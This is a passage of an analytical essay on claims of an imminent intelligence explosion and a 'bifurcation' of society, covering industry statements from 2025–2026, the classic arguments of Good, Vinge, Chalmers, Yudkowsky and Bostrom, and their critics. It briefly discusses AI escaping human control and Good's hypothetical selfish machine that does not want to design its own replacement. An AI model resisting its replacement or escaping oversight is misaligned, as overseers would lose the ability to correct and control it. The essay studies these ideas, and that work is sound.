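# Claims of an imminent intelligence explosion and a "bifurcation" of society in Silicon Valley: the arguments and their critics

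## What is being claimed: an intelligence explosion, a singularity and a bifurcation

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which better AI builds still better AI at a rising rate. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965, and for decades it was used mainly by philosophers, science-fiction writers and a small circle of technologists. In 2025 and 2026, the heads of several of the largest AI companies began to say in public that the process had started or was about to. Many of them add that it will either divide society into winners and losers or set society on one of two very different paths.

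### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return; Fortune (2025) took Altman to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Most of the essay is milder. Altman expected whole classes of jobs to go but people to adapt, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, and he described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical only to someone looking ahead. In July 2026 he was more direct, saying on a podcast, "We are now in the singularity," according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, though he still saw no single moment as the tipping point. Elon Musk had announced the singularity's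 arrival on X a few weeks earlier, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026) reported in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in", a definition that makes the claim very hard to disprove. A month later he made a firmer claim. He told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster.

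Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the fullest argument in a post on X on November 22, 2026. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, and what people do over the next year will shape the world they live in afterwards, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports his view that researchers have probably solved the scientific problems of making AI more capable, and that AI still lacks specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. He argues that AI research demands less intellect than proving the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician had just done with an AI model's help. He concludes that models will automate AI research, improve themselves in clearly superhuman ways, and then speed up biology, economics and weapons research until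 people can no longer follow what is going on.

The argument relies heavily on the comparison with mathematics, which is not obviously fair. A computer can check a finished proof, but testing a new training method requires an experiment, often an expensive one, and Wang himself lists experimentation among the remaining gaps. In a follow-up post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reprints, he also insisted that the path is "not inevitable". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with the essay but pointed out, as Common Dreams reported, that Wang never said Meta would slow down.

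Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, complained that "none of them has actually defined what they mean", referring to the executives making these announcements. The Week quotes him as saying that the singularity has not come under any definition he could think of. He argues that people can still switch the machines off. He doubts that later generations will pick out any single moment as the singularity, and if they do, he does not expect it to fall in this decade. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic, called talk of a singularity "all made up" shortly before Altman's podcast remark, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’*. In the same interview, which Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) covers, he urged policymakers not to act on "science fiction".

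### Five terms that run together

Marcus's complaint is fair at least in that the speakers use several words almost interchangeably, though they refer to different things. *Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is AI doing the work that produces its more capable successors. An *intelligence explosion* is one pattern RSI might follow, in which each improvement comes sooner than the last. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans in virtually all domains. *Takeoff* is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and it is fast if it lasts months or less. The *singularity*, a word that the novelist Vernor Vinge did most to popularise, is the point after which change is too fast or too strange for people to predict or control.

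None of these implies the others. A laboratory could hand its research to AI and find that each gain takes more work than the last, which would be recursive self-improvement without an explosion. Superintelligence could also arrive after decades of steady human work. Altman's essay predicts a takeoff that would hardly be a singularity by the definitions above, since he thinks living through the change will "feel impressive but manageable".

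The level at which superintelligence begins is just as loosely defined. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that there is no generally agreed technical threshold. The singularity may have no visible threshold either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom The Week also quotes, compares it to crossing the horizon of a black hole, where the traveller is cut off for good while everything nearby looks the same. The comparison is apt, but it means that everyday experience can't show whether the singularity has begun, so anyone who says it has needs to name some other sign.

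The term "recursive self-improvement" causes the most confusion, because it covers both a routine engineering practice and a loss of human control. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes splitting it in two. In *weak recursion*, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried the material for new track, and programmers write software with software. Ball regards this as the historical norm. In *strong recursion*, a technology can plan and develop its successor on its own. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened, even among humans, since parents do not design better brains for their children.

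Ball applied the distinction to a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Ball suspects that human researchers very often specify those tasks, working towards goals that human managers set. In Hyperdimensional, he concludes from this evidence that there is ample weak recursion and almost no strong recursion. Altman made a similar distinction in 2025, when he called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

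Huang goes further. According to 龙's Chinese-language news report *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠*, he told a conference in September 2026 that RSI is a bundle of reasonable techniques, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and that some people have weaponised the term to suggest a process spiralling out of control. He also said that a company still has to test whatever it releases.

The distinction is useful, but it separates cases by who is in charge, not by how fast capabilities improve. Weak recursion could be very fast, and Ball thinks it could make capabilities rise faster over the coming year or so than they ever have. In principle, an explosion could happen with human managers still approving each step, and a fully autonomous process could be slow. Wang has the strong kind in mind when he says it is hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained" self-improvement.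 Evidence that engineers now use AI for most of their coding is relevant to the weak kind.

### Exponential growth and something faster

In mathematical terms, "explosion" means more than exponential growth. Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every 12 months. It grows 1,024-fold in ten years and about a millionfold in twenty. That is fast, but no date on the curve is special, because the quantity is finite at every moment and each doubling takes the same time.

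If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the first takes 12 months, the next ones take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. The total never passes 24 months, however many doublings are added, so infinitely many fit into that time. If capability starts at 1, then at the end of each doubling it equals 24/(24 − *t*), where *t* is the number of months elapsed. That gives 2 at month 12, 4 at month 18 and 8 at month 21. At month 24 the formula divides by zero, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

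The percentage growth rate is constant on the exponential curve, while on the other it rises in proportion to capability, as one would expect if an AI twice as capable improved AI at twice the percentage rate.

Acceleration alone does not produce an end date, however. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on), growth is faster than exponential, but the total time still increases without limit as doublings are added.

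| Growth in capability | Every doubling takes 12 months | Doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3 ... months | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | month 12 | month 12 | month 12 |
| 4-fold | month 24 | month 18 | month 18 |
| 8-fold | month 36 | month 22 | month 21 |
| 32-fold | month 60 | month 27.4 | month 23.25 |
| 1,024-fold | month 120 | month 35.1 | 17 hours before month 24 |
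| about 1,000,000-fold | month 240 | month 43.2 | 1 minute before month 24 |

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the last column can only apply until chips, energy or ideas run short. Believers in an explosion need only several quick doublings before those limits slow growth. Halving the doubling time each step is also just a convenient assumption. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, the end date would move out to ten years, and if each took 10 percent longer, growth would keep slowing and there would be no end date.

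The three columns are identical in the first row and stay close for some time, so early data do little to distinguish them. One doubling of the pace, such as METR reported, could be the first step of an accelerating series or a single jump onto a steeper but ordinary exponential. Altman's wording fits both. He speaks of "exponential technological progress", which taken strictly rules out a mathematical singularity, but a few paragraphs earlier he says that the rate of progress will keep accelerating.

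### What "bifurcation" means

In the mathematics of dynamical systems, which change over time according to a rule, a bifurcation is a parameter value at which the possible outcomes change in kind. For example, a plastic ruler standing on end stays straight under a light load and springs back after a nudge. Past a certain load, it bows to the left or right. A very small increase in pressure has replaced one stable position with two, and a slight push determines which one the ruler takes. The textbook equation is d*x*/d*t* = *rx* − *x*³. When *r* is negative, *x* always settles at zero. When *r* is positive, *x* can still balance at zero, but the slightest disturbance sends it to either +√*r* or −√*r*.

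People who talk about AI use the image of a bifurcation without the mathematics. Altman said in July 2026 that this is a period when "the curve can go one way or another", towards AI authoritarianism or liberty. A year earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a letter that the rest of the decade would decide whether superintelligence becomes a tool of personal empowerment or a force for replacing large parts of society (reproduced in SV Daily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta*, 2025). Wang gives the decision a year. They use various words for the idea, and "bifurcation" is a label for a family of such statements, with no founding text or agreed doctrine. The label can also mislead, because a ruler under heavy load cannot stay straight for long, but nobody in this group has shown that a society under pressure from AI cannot settle somewhere in the middle.

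The word "bifurcation" covers two claims that need different evidence. One is a split between groups of people within a single future, where some own or command AI and others lose their bargaining power, as in the forecast of a "permanent underclass". Economists can measure this gap in wages and wealth as it opens. Huang accepts a mild version when he says that the person who takes your job will be someone who uses AI. The other claim is a split between possible futures, such as abundance or extinction, in which everyone shares the same fate. Only one of these futures will happen, so there will be no data on the alternative, and the case has to rest on argument and models. The two splits need not coincide, since extinction would leave no winners and a world of great abundance might still contain an underclass.

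### The chain of claims

Put together, the declarations amount to an argument with five links:

1. AI can automate AI research.
2. The resulting loop accelerates, so that each round of improvement comes sooner than the last.
3. This happens soon, within years.
4. Superior intelligence quickly remakes the world outside the laboratory.
5. The result divides people, or possible futures, in two.

The links are separate claims, so their order matters less than it seems to. The second does not follow from the first, because full automation might give one large speed-up and then level off. The third is only about timing, and someone could accept the others but think the date is wrong by fifty years. The fourth extends the argument from computing to factories, hospitals and law. Moderate doubts about each link compound, so a person who gives each an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones hold should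 give all five together about 33 percent.

Few people in this debate accept or reject all five claims. Wang comes close to accepting them all, though he thinks leaders can still change the outcome. Altman accepts the first three and a weaker version of the fourth, since in his account people in the 2030s still love their families and swim in lakes. Bostrom sees "first stirrings" of self-improvement but thinks current systems lack the important ability to keep learning from experience. He compares them to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

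Huang accepts some links of the argument and rejects others, which can make his position look contradictory. In September 2026 he declared that OpenAI's Astra model had reached AGI (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*), and he accepts self-improvement as an engineering method. But he denies that the loop will escape control or destroy half of American jobs. The economist Basil Halperin, whom Roytburg interviewed, is less impressed by the machines than Huang but still expects a large effect, "the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard". Halperin looks for evidence of the fourth link in real interest rates, which by his rule of thumb should rise about one percentage point for every extra point of economic growth. They have climbed three to four points since 2021, but he attributes only some of that rise to AI spending and sees nothing near a singularity.

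Society could divide even without a feedback loop or a takeoff. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, replying to Wang's essay, said that there is no risk of superintelligence coming and that the danger is the "technofascists" who control the software. Common Dreams, which quotes her reply, adds that existing systems for surveillance, manipulation and automated warfare can already increase the power of governments and corporations over ordinary people.

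## The classic argument, premise by premise

The idea that machines could design better machines in an accelerating loop is much older than the companies that now announce it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" will clearly occur. He thought either Utopia or the extermination of the human race might follow, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

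### Good's argument in five steps

The version that people quote came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument takes only a few lines, which break down into five steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
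3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can, including machines better than itself.
4. Its successors can do the same in their turn.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence will fall far behind.

Good considered the fifth step unquestionable. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

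The second step is hard to dispute. The third depends on the reasoning that if the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design something better than itself. But Good compares the machine with a single person, whereas thousands of specialists design a modern computer, using tools and notes that earlier specialists left them. A machine could outthink each of them and still be a worse designer than the industry as a whole. The premises also leave open how much better each machine is than the last, and how long it takes to make.

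On the first step, Good thought it more probable than not that people would build the machine within the twentieth century. They didn't, but his error about the date doesn't affect the other steps. He was more accurate about the design, expecting "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading models are very large artificial neural networks.

### Vinge adds a date and a wall

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range, which ends four years from now, largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also listed more routes than Good had: a computer that "wakes up", large networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

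Vinge's larger addition was the claim that past the singularity "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because their most careful extrapolations now ran into "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge thought our models would fail because the new intelligences would differ from people as people differ from animals. He thought speed alone would not produce that difference, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never reach a human insight.

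Superior intelligence does not imply unpredictability as directly as Vinge suggests. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) points out that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its moves but could foresee that it would win. Someone who knows a system's goal can predict a good deal about the outcome. And if every model fails at the singularity, that includes the models behind confident forecasts of abundance or extinction.

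Vinge also said that if he was wrong, he would expect hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would then have very powerful computers that never developed minds. Transistor counts kept rising for another two decades, which removes one reason to dismiss his forecast but is not evidence for or against a runaway. His claim that nobody could prevent the singularity is a separate one.

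### Chalmers: from AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers turned these ideas into an argument that an opponent can attack at a definite point. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

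1. People will build AI before long.
2. AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. AI++ will follow soon after AI+.

Chalmers attaches the proviso "absent defeaters" to each premise and to the conclusion that AI++ will exist before too long. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument as a talk and complained, in a piece on the website of the technology-ethics think tank IEET, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The printed article defines all three, but only by comparing amounts of intelligence, so it assumes that such amounts exist.

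"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a person could accept every premise and still expect nothing dramatic before 2100. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. It could be a disaster, a lack of resources, a ban, or reluctance. Chalmers does not define it as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would make the conclusion trivial. Good (1962) had already described one example, a selfish machine that does not want to design its own replacement. His remedy was to let it improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger. Chalmers considers such motives, whether human or artificial, the most likely reason an explosion would not happen.

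He defends the first premise by arguing that blind evolution produced human-level intelligence, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on whether the method that produces AI is *extendible*, meaning that its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes intelligent beings but is not extendible. Copying a brain into a computer is not extendible either, because a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original. Learning algorithms are extendible, and current models come from them, so this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

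The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the designers of the first. In Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail, the first gain is 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good's steps require, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point.

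Chalmers offers little evidence that the first series is the right one. His example is that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both objections are sound. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this premise, which he thought was the most open to attack.

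### Yudkowsky: the return on thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats the same issue as a question about investment. He asks how much more thinking an AI gets back if it uses its thinking to improve how it thinks.

He illustrates this "return on cognitive reinvestment" with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The team shut it down after 28 minutes, or 14 doublings, when the level had grown about 16,000-fold.

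The growth was this slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late, from the gradual breakdown of fission products. The prompt neutrons alone gave a *k* of 0.9946. Yudkowsky notes that if they had given a *k* of 1.0006, the pile's reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. The gain per round would have been the same, but the rounds would have been much shorter. An intelligence explosion also depends on both the gain per round and the length of each round, and most of the argument since Good has been about the gain. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the length of a round rapidly approaches zero.

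Yudkowsky describes three possible worlds. In the "intelligence fizzle", results grow only with the logarithm of effort. A million units of effort yield 6 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 6 raises the yield to 6.000003. In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. AI then gradually raises the growth rate, but no single system matters much. In the "intelligence explosion", an AI can reinvest its gains in a larger, faster or better-organised brain, which people never could.

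His evidence for the third world comes largely from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in cognition did not require exponentially more selection. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also comes from natural selection, which can improve a brain without any understanding of it, whereas engineers mostly have to find out why a change works. His proposed method has held up better. He wants each side to write down its curve of returns and name the historical observations that would refute it.

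### Bostrom's formula and the choice of units

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom expressed the question as a fraction, which Thorstad reproduces:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. The formula is true by definition, like "speed equals distance divided by time", so it can't be used to make predictions until someone specifies how the two quantities behave. If the AI does the work, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*, then how intelligence grows depends on how recalcitrance behaves.

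| Recalcitrance as *I* rises | Rate of improvement | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| rises as *I*² | proportional to 1/*I* | keeps slowing |
| rises as *I* | constant | a straight line |
| stays constant | proportional to *I* | exponential |
| falls as 1/*I* | proportional to *I*² | infinite in finite time |

Bostrom uses the last row for his fastest case. In the version Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

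One could measure optimization power by counting researchers, adjusting for their skill, and adding the work that AI systems do. Recalcitrance would then be that total divided by the resulting improvement. Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance was Moore's law (the observed doubling of transistors per chip about every two years) and advances in software. If capability doubles every 18 months on constant effort, each further unit of capability must take less effort than the one before. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant. Citing work by economists, he reports that sustaining Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort.

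That correction weakens the argument less than it seems to, because it concerns research effort per doubling, while the formula uses effort per unit. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies transistor counts about three-million-fold. Even with eighteen times the research effort, each additional transistor took less than one hundred-thousandth as much research at the end as at the start. If intelligence rose in step with transistor counts, and research effort rose with intelligence, the result would still be runaway growth.

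Thorstad argues more convincingly that intelligence does not rise in step with the number of transistors. If it did, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. He cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found exponential growth in computing power but only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

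Here too, the result depends on the unit. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, in which a given gap between two players always means the same odds, and a gap of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a player's rating rises linearly, their odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Chalmers had warned that if the argument succeeds on any measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on a rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. So we can't say whether intelligence grows exponentially without first choosing a unit. For a self-improvement loop, the natural choice is the rate at which a system can do AI research, since that is what feeds back into the loop.

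### Is intelligence one quantity?

François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras programming library, rejected the idea of a general scale in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses, and that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

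Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He says that the theorem averages over worlds with no pattern in them, and that nobody lives in such a world. One example of a general method is a rule for predicting coin tosses that Laplace made famous. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two-thirds. The rule learns the bias of any coin and loses very little accuracy if the coin is fair. A person is more general still, because a person can also notice when heads and tails alternate. This disposes of the theorem as an objection and gives "more general" a usable meaning, which is doing well across more of the real world's environments.

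Chollet's other argument is harder to answer. He wrote that exceptionally clever people do not take over the world because most human ability resides in language, books, tools and institutions. He argued that no human alone can build a mind greater than their own, and that no future AI will be able to do so alone either, because it takes a civilisation to build AI. This is the gap in Good's third step, since a machine could surpass any one person without surpassing everyone together.

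In reply, Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days without studying human games. It played far better than any human, even though civilisation had spent centuries on the game. He also notes that Kasparov once played a single game against thousands of people coordinating online, and won. He thinks groups of people pool their intelligence badly because speech is slow.

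The examples show that one system can overtake a civilisation at something, but they are weaker evidence about AI research. The rules of Go fit into a short program, so AlphaGo Zero could play as many games as its hardware allowed and get each result immediately. Testing a new way of training a large model takes time and computing power. Yudkowsky made some allowance for this. He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had no faster computers, progress might become 50 times faster, though he had no measurement to support the number.

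The two men agree more than the title of Chollet's essay implies. In a clip from the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and says that anyone can accelerate a problem-solving process. He denies only that an explosion follows, arguing that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. According to The Decoder, he has since founded Ndea, a laboratory that aims to speed up science with AI that learns from experience.

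Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter object that there is no single scale of intelligence for machines to move up. Nobody can rank a chess program, a sheepdog and a midwife by overall intelligence. If there is no such scale, Chalmers's term "AI++", meaning a machine as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice, does not describe any particular kind of machine.

Chalmers gives the best reply, which doesn't depend on the ladder. The argument requires only some ability *G* that amplifies itself, so that a system with more *G* can build systems with proportionately more *G*. It also requires some other ability *H* that people care about and that rises when *G* rises enough. *G* might be skill at programming, or at AI research in general, and *H* some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can start the process, both will explode, whether or not "intelligence" refers to anything. Riemer and Peter's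 objection then no longer refutes the argument, but it still leaves the question of which abilities rise with *G*. Chalmers calls this a "substantive open question" and thinks the link is more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

In November 2026, rapid gains by AI in mathematics and coding prompted the economist Robin Hanson to ask the same question on his blog, Overcoming Bias: how many dimensions does intelligence have? If it has few, an AI that becomes superhuman in a couple of subjects has learned how to learn and will pick up the rest easily, but if it has many, developers must work on each subject separately. Hanson recalls that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about this long ago. He bets that cleverer people owe their advantage mostly to better brain hardware, not to a small set of general tricks. He concludes that an AI that improved explosively in mathematics and coding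 could not learn most other jobs much faster, and would still take decades to spread widely through the economy.

The pattern of progress gives Hanson some support. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI predicts protein structures when it is already far into its takeoff. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, largely solved that problem in 2020, though it was specialised and could not do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. Hanson also mentions the common explanation that mathematics and code improved fastest because computers can check the answers, which suggests slower progress in fields where computers can't check them.

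Still, a system that excels at AI research does not have to be good at other jobs itself. Chalmers notes that *G* need only go along with the ability to *create* systems that have *H*. An AI that knows nothing about plumbing might be very good at training one that does. Hanson would presumably answer that the second AI still needs its own data and a long development effort. The disagreement is then about how much work each new skill takes and whether that amount falls as AI gets better at research.

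Writing in *Science* in 2026, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas reject the idea of a single superior mind but still expect an intelligence explosion, a social and plural one in which intelligence grows among many interacting minds. Yudkowsky had said in the MIRI reply that it hardly matters whether a system is one agent or a hundred if it behaves coherently from the outside. Good thought that if machines communicated closely enough, whether they counted as one or several would be a matter of definition. A plural explosion is therefore compatible with the classic argument, but it changes what people should measure, because testing one model at a time would miss improvement that comes from better organisation. Kasparov's victory shows that adding minds can achieve very little, although AI agents are not limited to the speed of human conversation.

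### Does each step make the next at least as easy?

If *G* is the ability to do AI research, the argument still depends on the gains keeping up as the easy ones run out, and Thorstad doubts that they will. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

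Thorstad is right that adding AI researchers does not make new ideas easier to find, since the difficulty belongs to the problem and not to the people working on it. But the loop can accelerate anyway, because a better AI model adds to the supply of AI research, whereas a new medicine does not increase the number of chemists. If one doubling of capability makes the next require 1.5 times as much work, and also doubles the rate at which work gets done, the next doubling takes three-quarters as long. If the next doubling instead requires three times as much work, it takes 50% longer. Critics therefore have to show that ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of research grows, a comparison that economists express with the number *r*.

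Thorstad's second obstacle is the bottleneck. If one-tenth of a process cannot speed up at all, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast, however fast the rest becomes. Improving hardware requires mining materials, building factories and generating power, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents look for ways round an obstacle, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing for so long. That is true of many past bottlenecks but may not be true of the next. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study by the research organisation Forethought, offers a stronger reply. It considers a loop that runs on software improvements alone, with a fixed stock of computers. If such a loop is possible, slow chip factories cannot prevent it. Computing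 power would still be a bottleneck, because new software needs experiments and experiments need computing power. But even the limit in Thorstad's arithmetic is a tenfold acceleration of AI research, which would be an enormous change.

The third obstacle is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars. Everyone in the debate agrees that such limits must eventually end any growth process, but they matter to this argument only if they are close. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human intelligence is near the maximum that physics allows, and it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had stopped there. He adds that even if gains in intelligence soon diminished, a modest gain combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

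Thorstad's last argument is that proponents of an intelligence explosion bear the burden of proof. Most growth that looks explosive turns out to be the steep part of a curve that later flattens. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known model published in 1960 predicted it would reach infinity by 2026. In the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, it instead levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad considers it extraordinary to claim that intelligence will grow at such rates, and keep doing so until machines are as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond mice. He thinks such a claim needs many excellent reasons, and finds that Chalmers and Bostrom provide few.

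How extraordinary the claim seems depends on the comparison. No past technology has behaved this way. Yudkowsky prefers to compare humans with chimpanzees, since a modest biological difference between them enabled one species to reach the Moon. A single case cannot establish a growth rate, but it makes a large gap in ability seem less outlandish.

Thorstad is also arguing against a very strong claim. He concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A hundredfold gain takes fewer than seven doublings. His argument is strong against growth through many orders of magnitude, but much weaker against a short burst that stops at a level people would still find alarming.

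A view between these two is common among people who build the models. *Lossy self-improvement*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models are becoming central to making the next models. But it argues that an explosion requires a loop that is closed, produces a larger gain each time, and loses no efficiency as it runs. It predicts that friction will undermine all three conditions, and that progress will look closer to a straight line in retrospect but still be fast enough to destabilise society.

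### Which premises only measurement can settle

Good's second step, that designing machines is an intellectual activity, is true by definition. Part of Chalmers's third premise is also conceptual, because it follows from arithmetic that equal proportional gains will eventually pass any level and that shrinking ones may not. Whether intelligence is one quantity is partly a matter of definition too, and both sides can leave it undecided by using the version with *G* and *H*. Chollet, Riemer and Peter therefore cannot refute the explosion by showing that no universal scale exists, and its defenders cannot establish it by defining a machine that surpasses everyone at everything.

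The proportionality thesis can be tested empirically once someone has chosen a unit. One test would be to give the same computers and research problems to teams using successive generations of AI, and to see whether the gains in research speed grow or shrink from one generation to the next. Separately recording the time between generations would show whether the rounds are getting shorter. Answering Hanson's question requires evidence from outside mathematics and coding, such as how much data and effort it takes to bring an AI up to a professional standard in a subject where no computer can check the answers. Defeaters pose a different problem, because some of them are decisions that people have not yet made.

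Even good measurements would cover only the generations that exist. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example, that one point on a curve cannot show where the curve goes, also applies to these measurements. Strong or weak returns this year would be a reason to expect similar returns in the next round or two, but they could not establish what happens after fifty rounds.

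## Why the break is said to be near

Most arguments that a break is near take a quantity that has grown steadily, choose the level at which AI could take over its own research, and extend the trend to that level to get a date. The trend is usually the best-supported part of the argument, but the level is often a guess, and small changes to the level or the slope can move the date by years.

### From Kurzweil to "Situational Awareness"

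The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this kind of argument famous. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that progress speeds up because people use each generation of technology to build the next. His main evidence was a chart of computing power per dollar that began with the mechanical calculators of about 1900. Whenever engineers reached the limits of one kind of device, such as the vacuum tube, another replaced it and the curve kept rising. He calculated that the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second and used that figure as a threshold. Allowing extra years for the software, he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

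Computing did keep getting cheaper. The weak part of the argument was the threshold, because we learn almost nothing about how to program a mind by counting the brain's operations.

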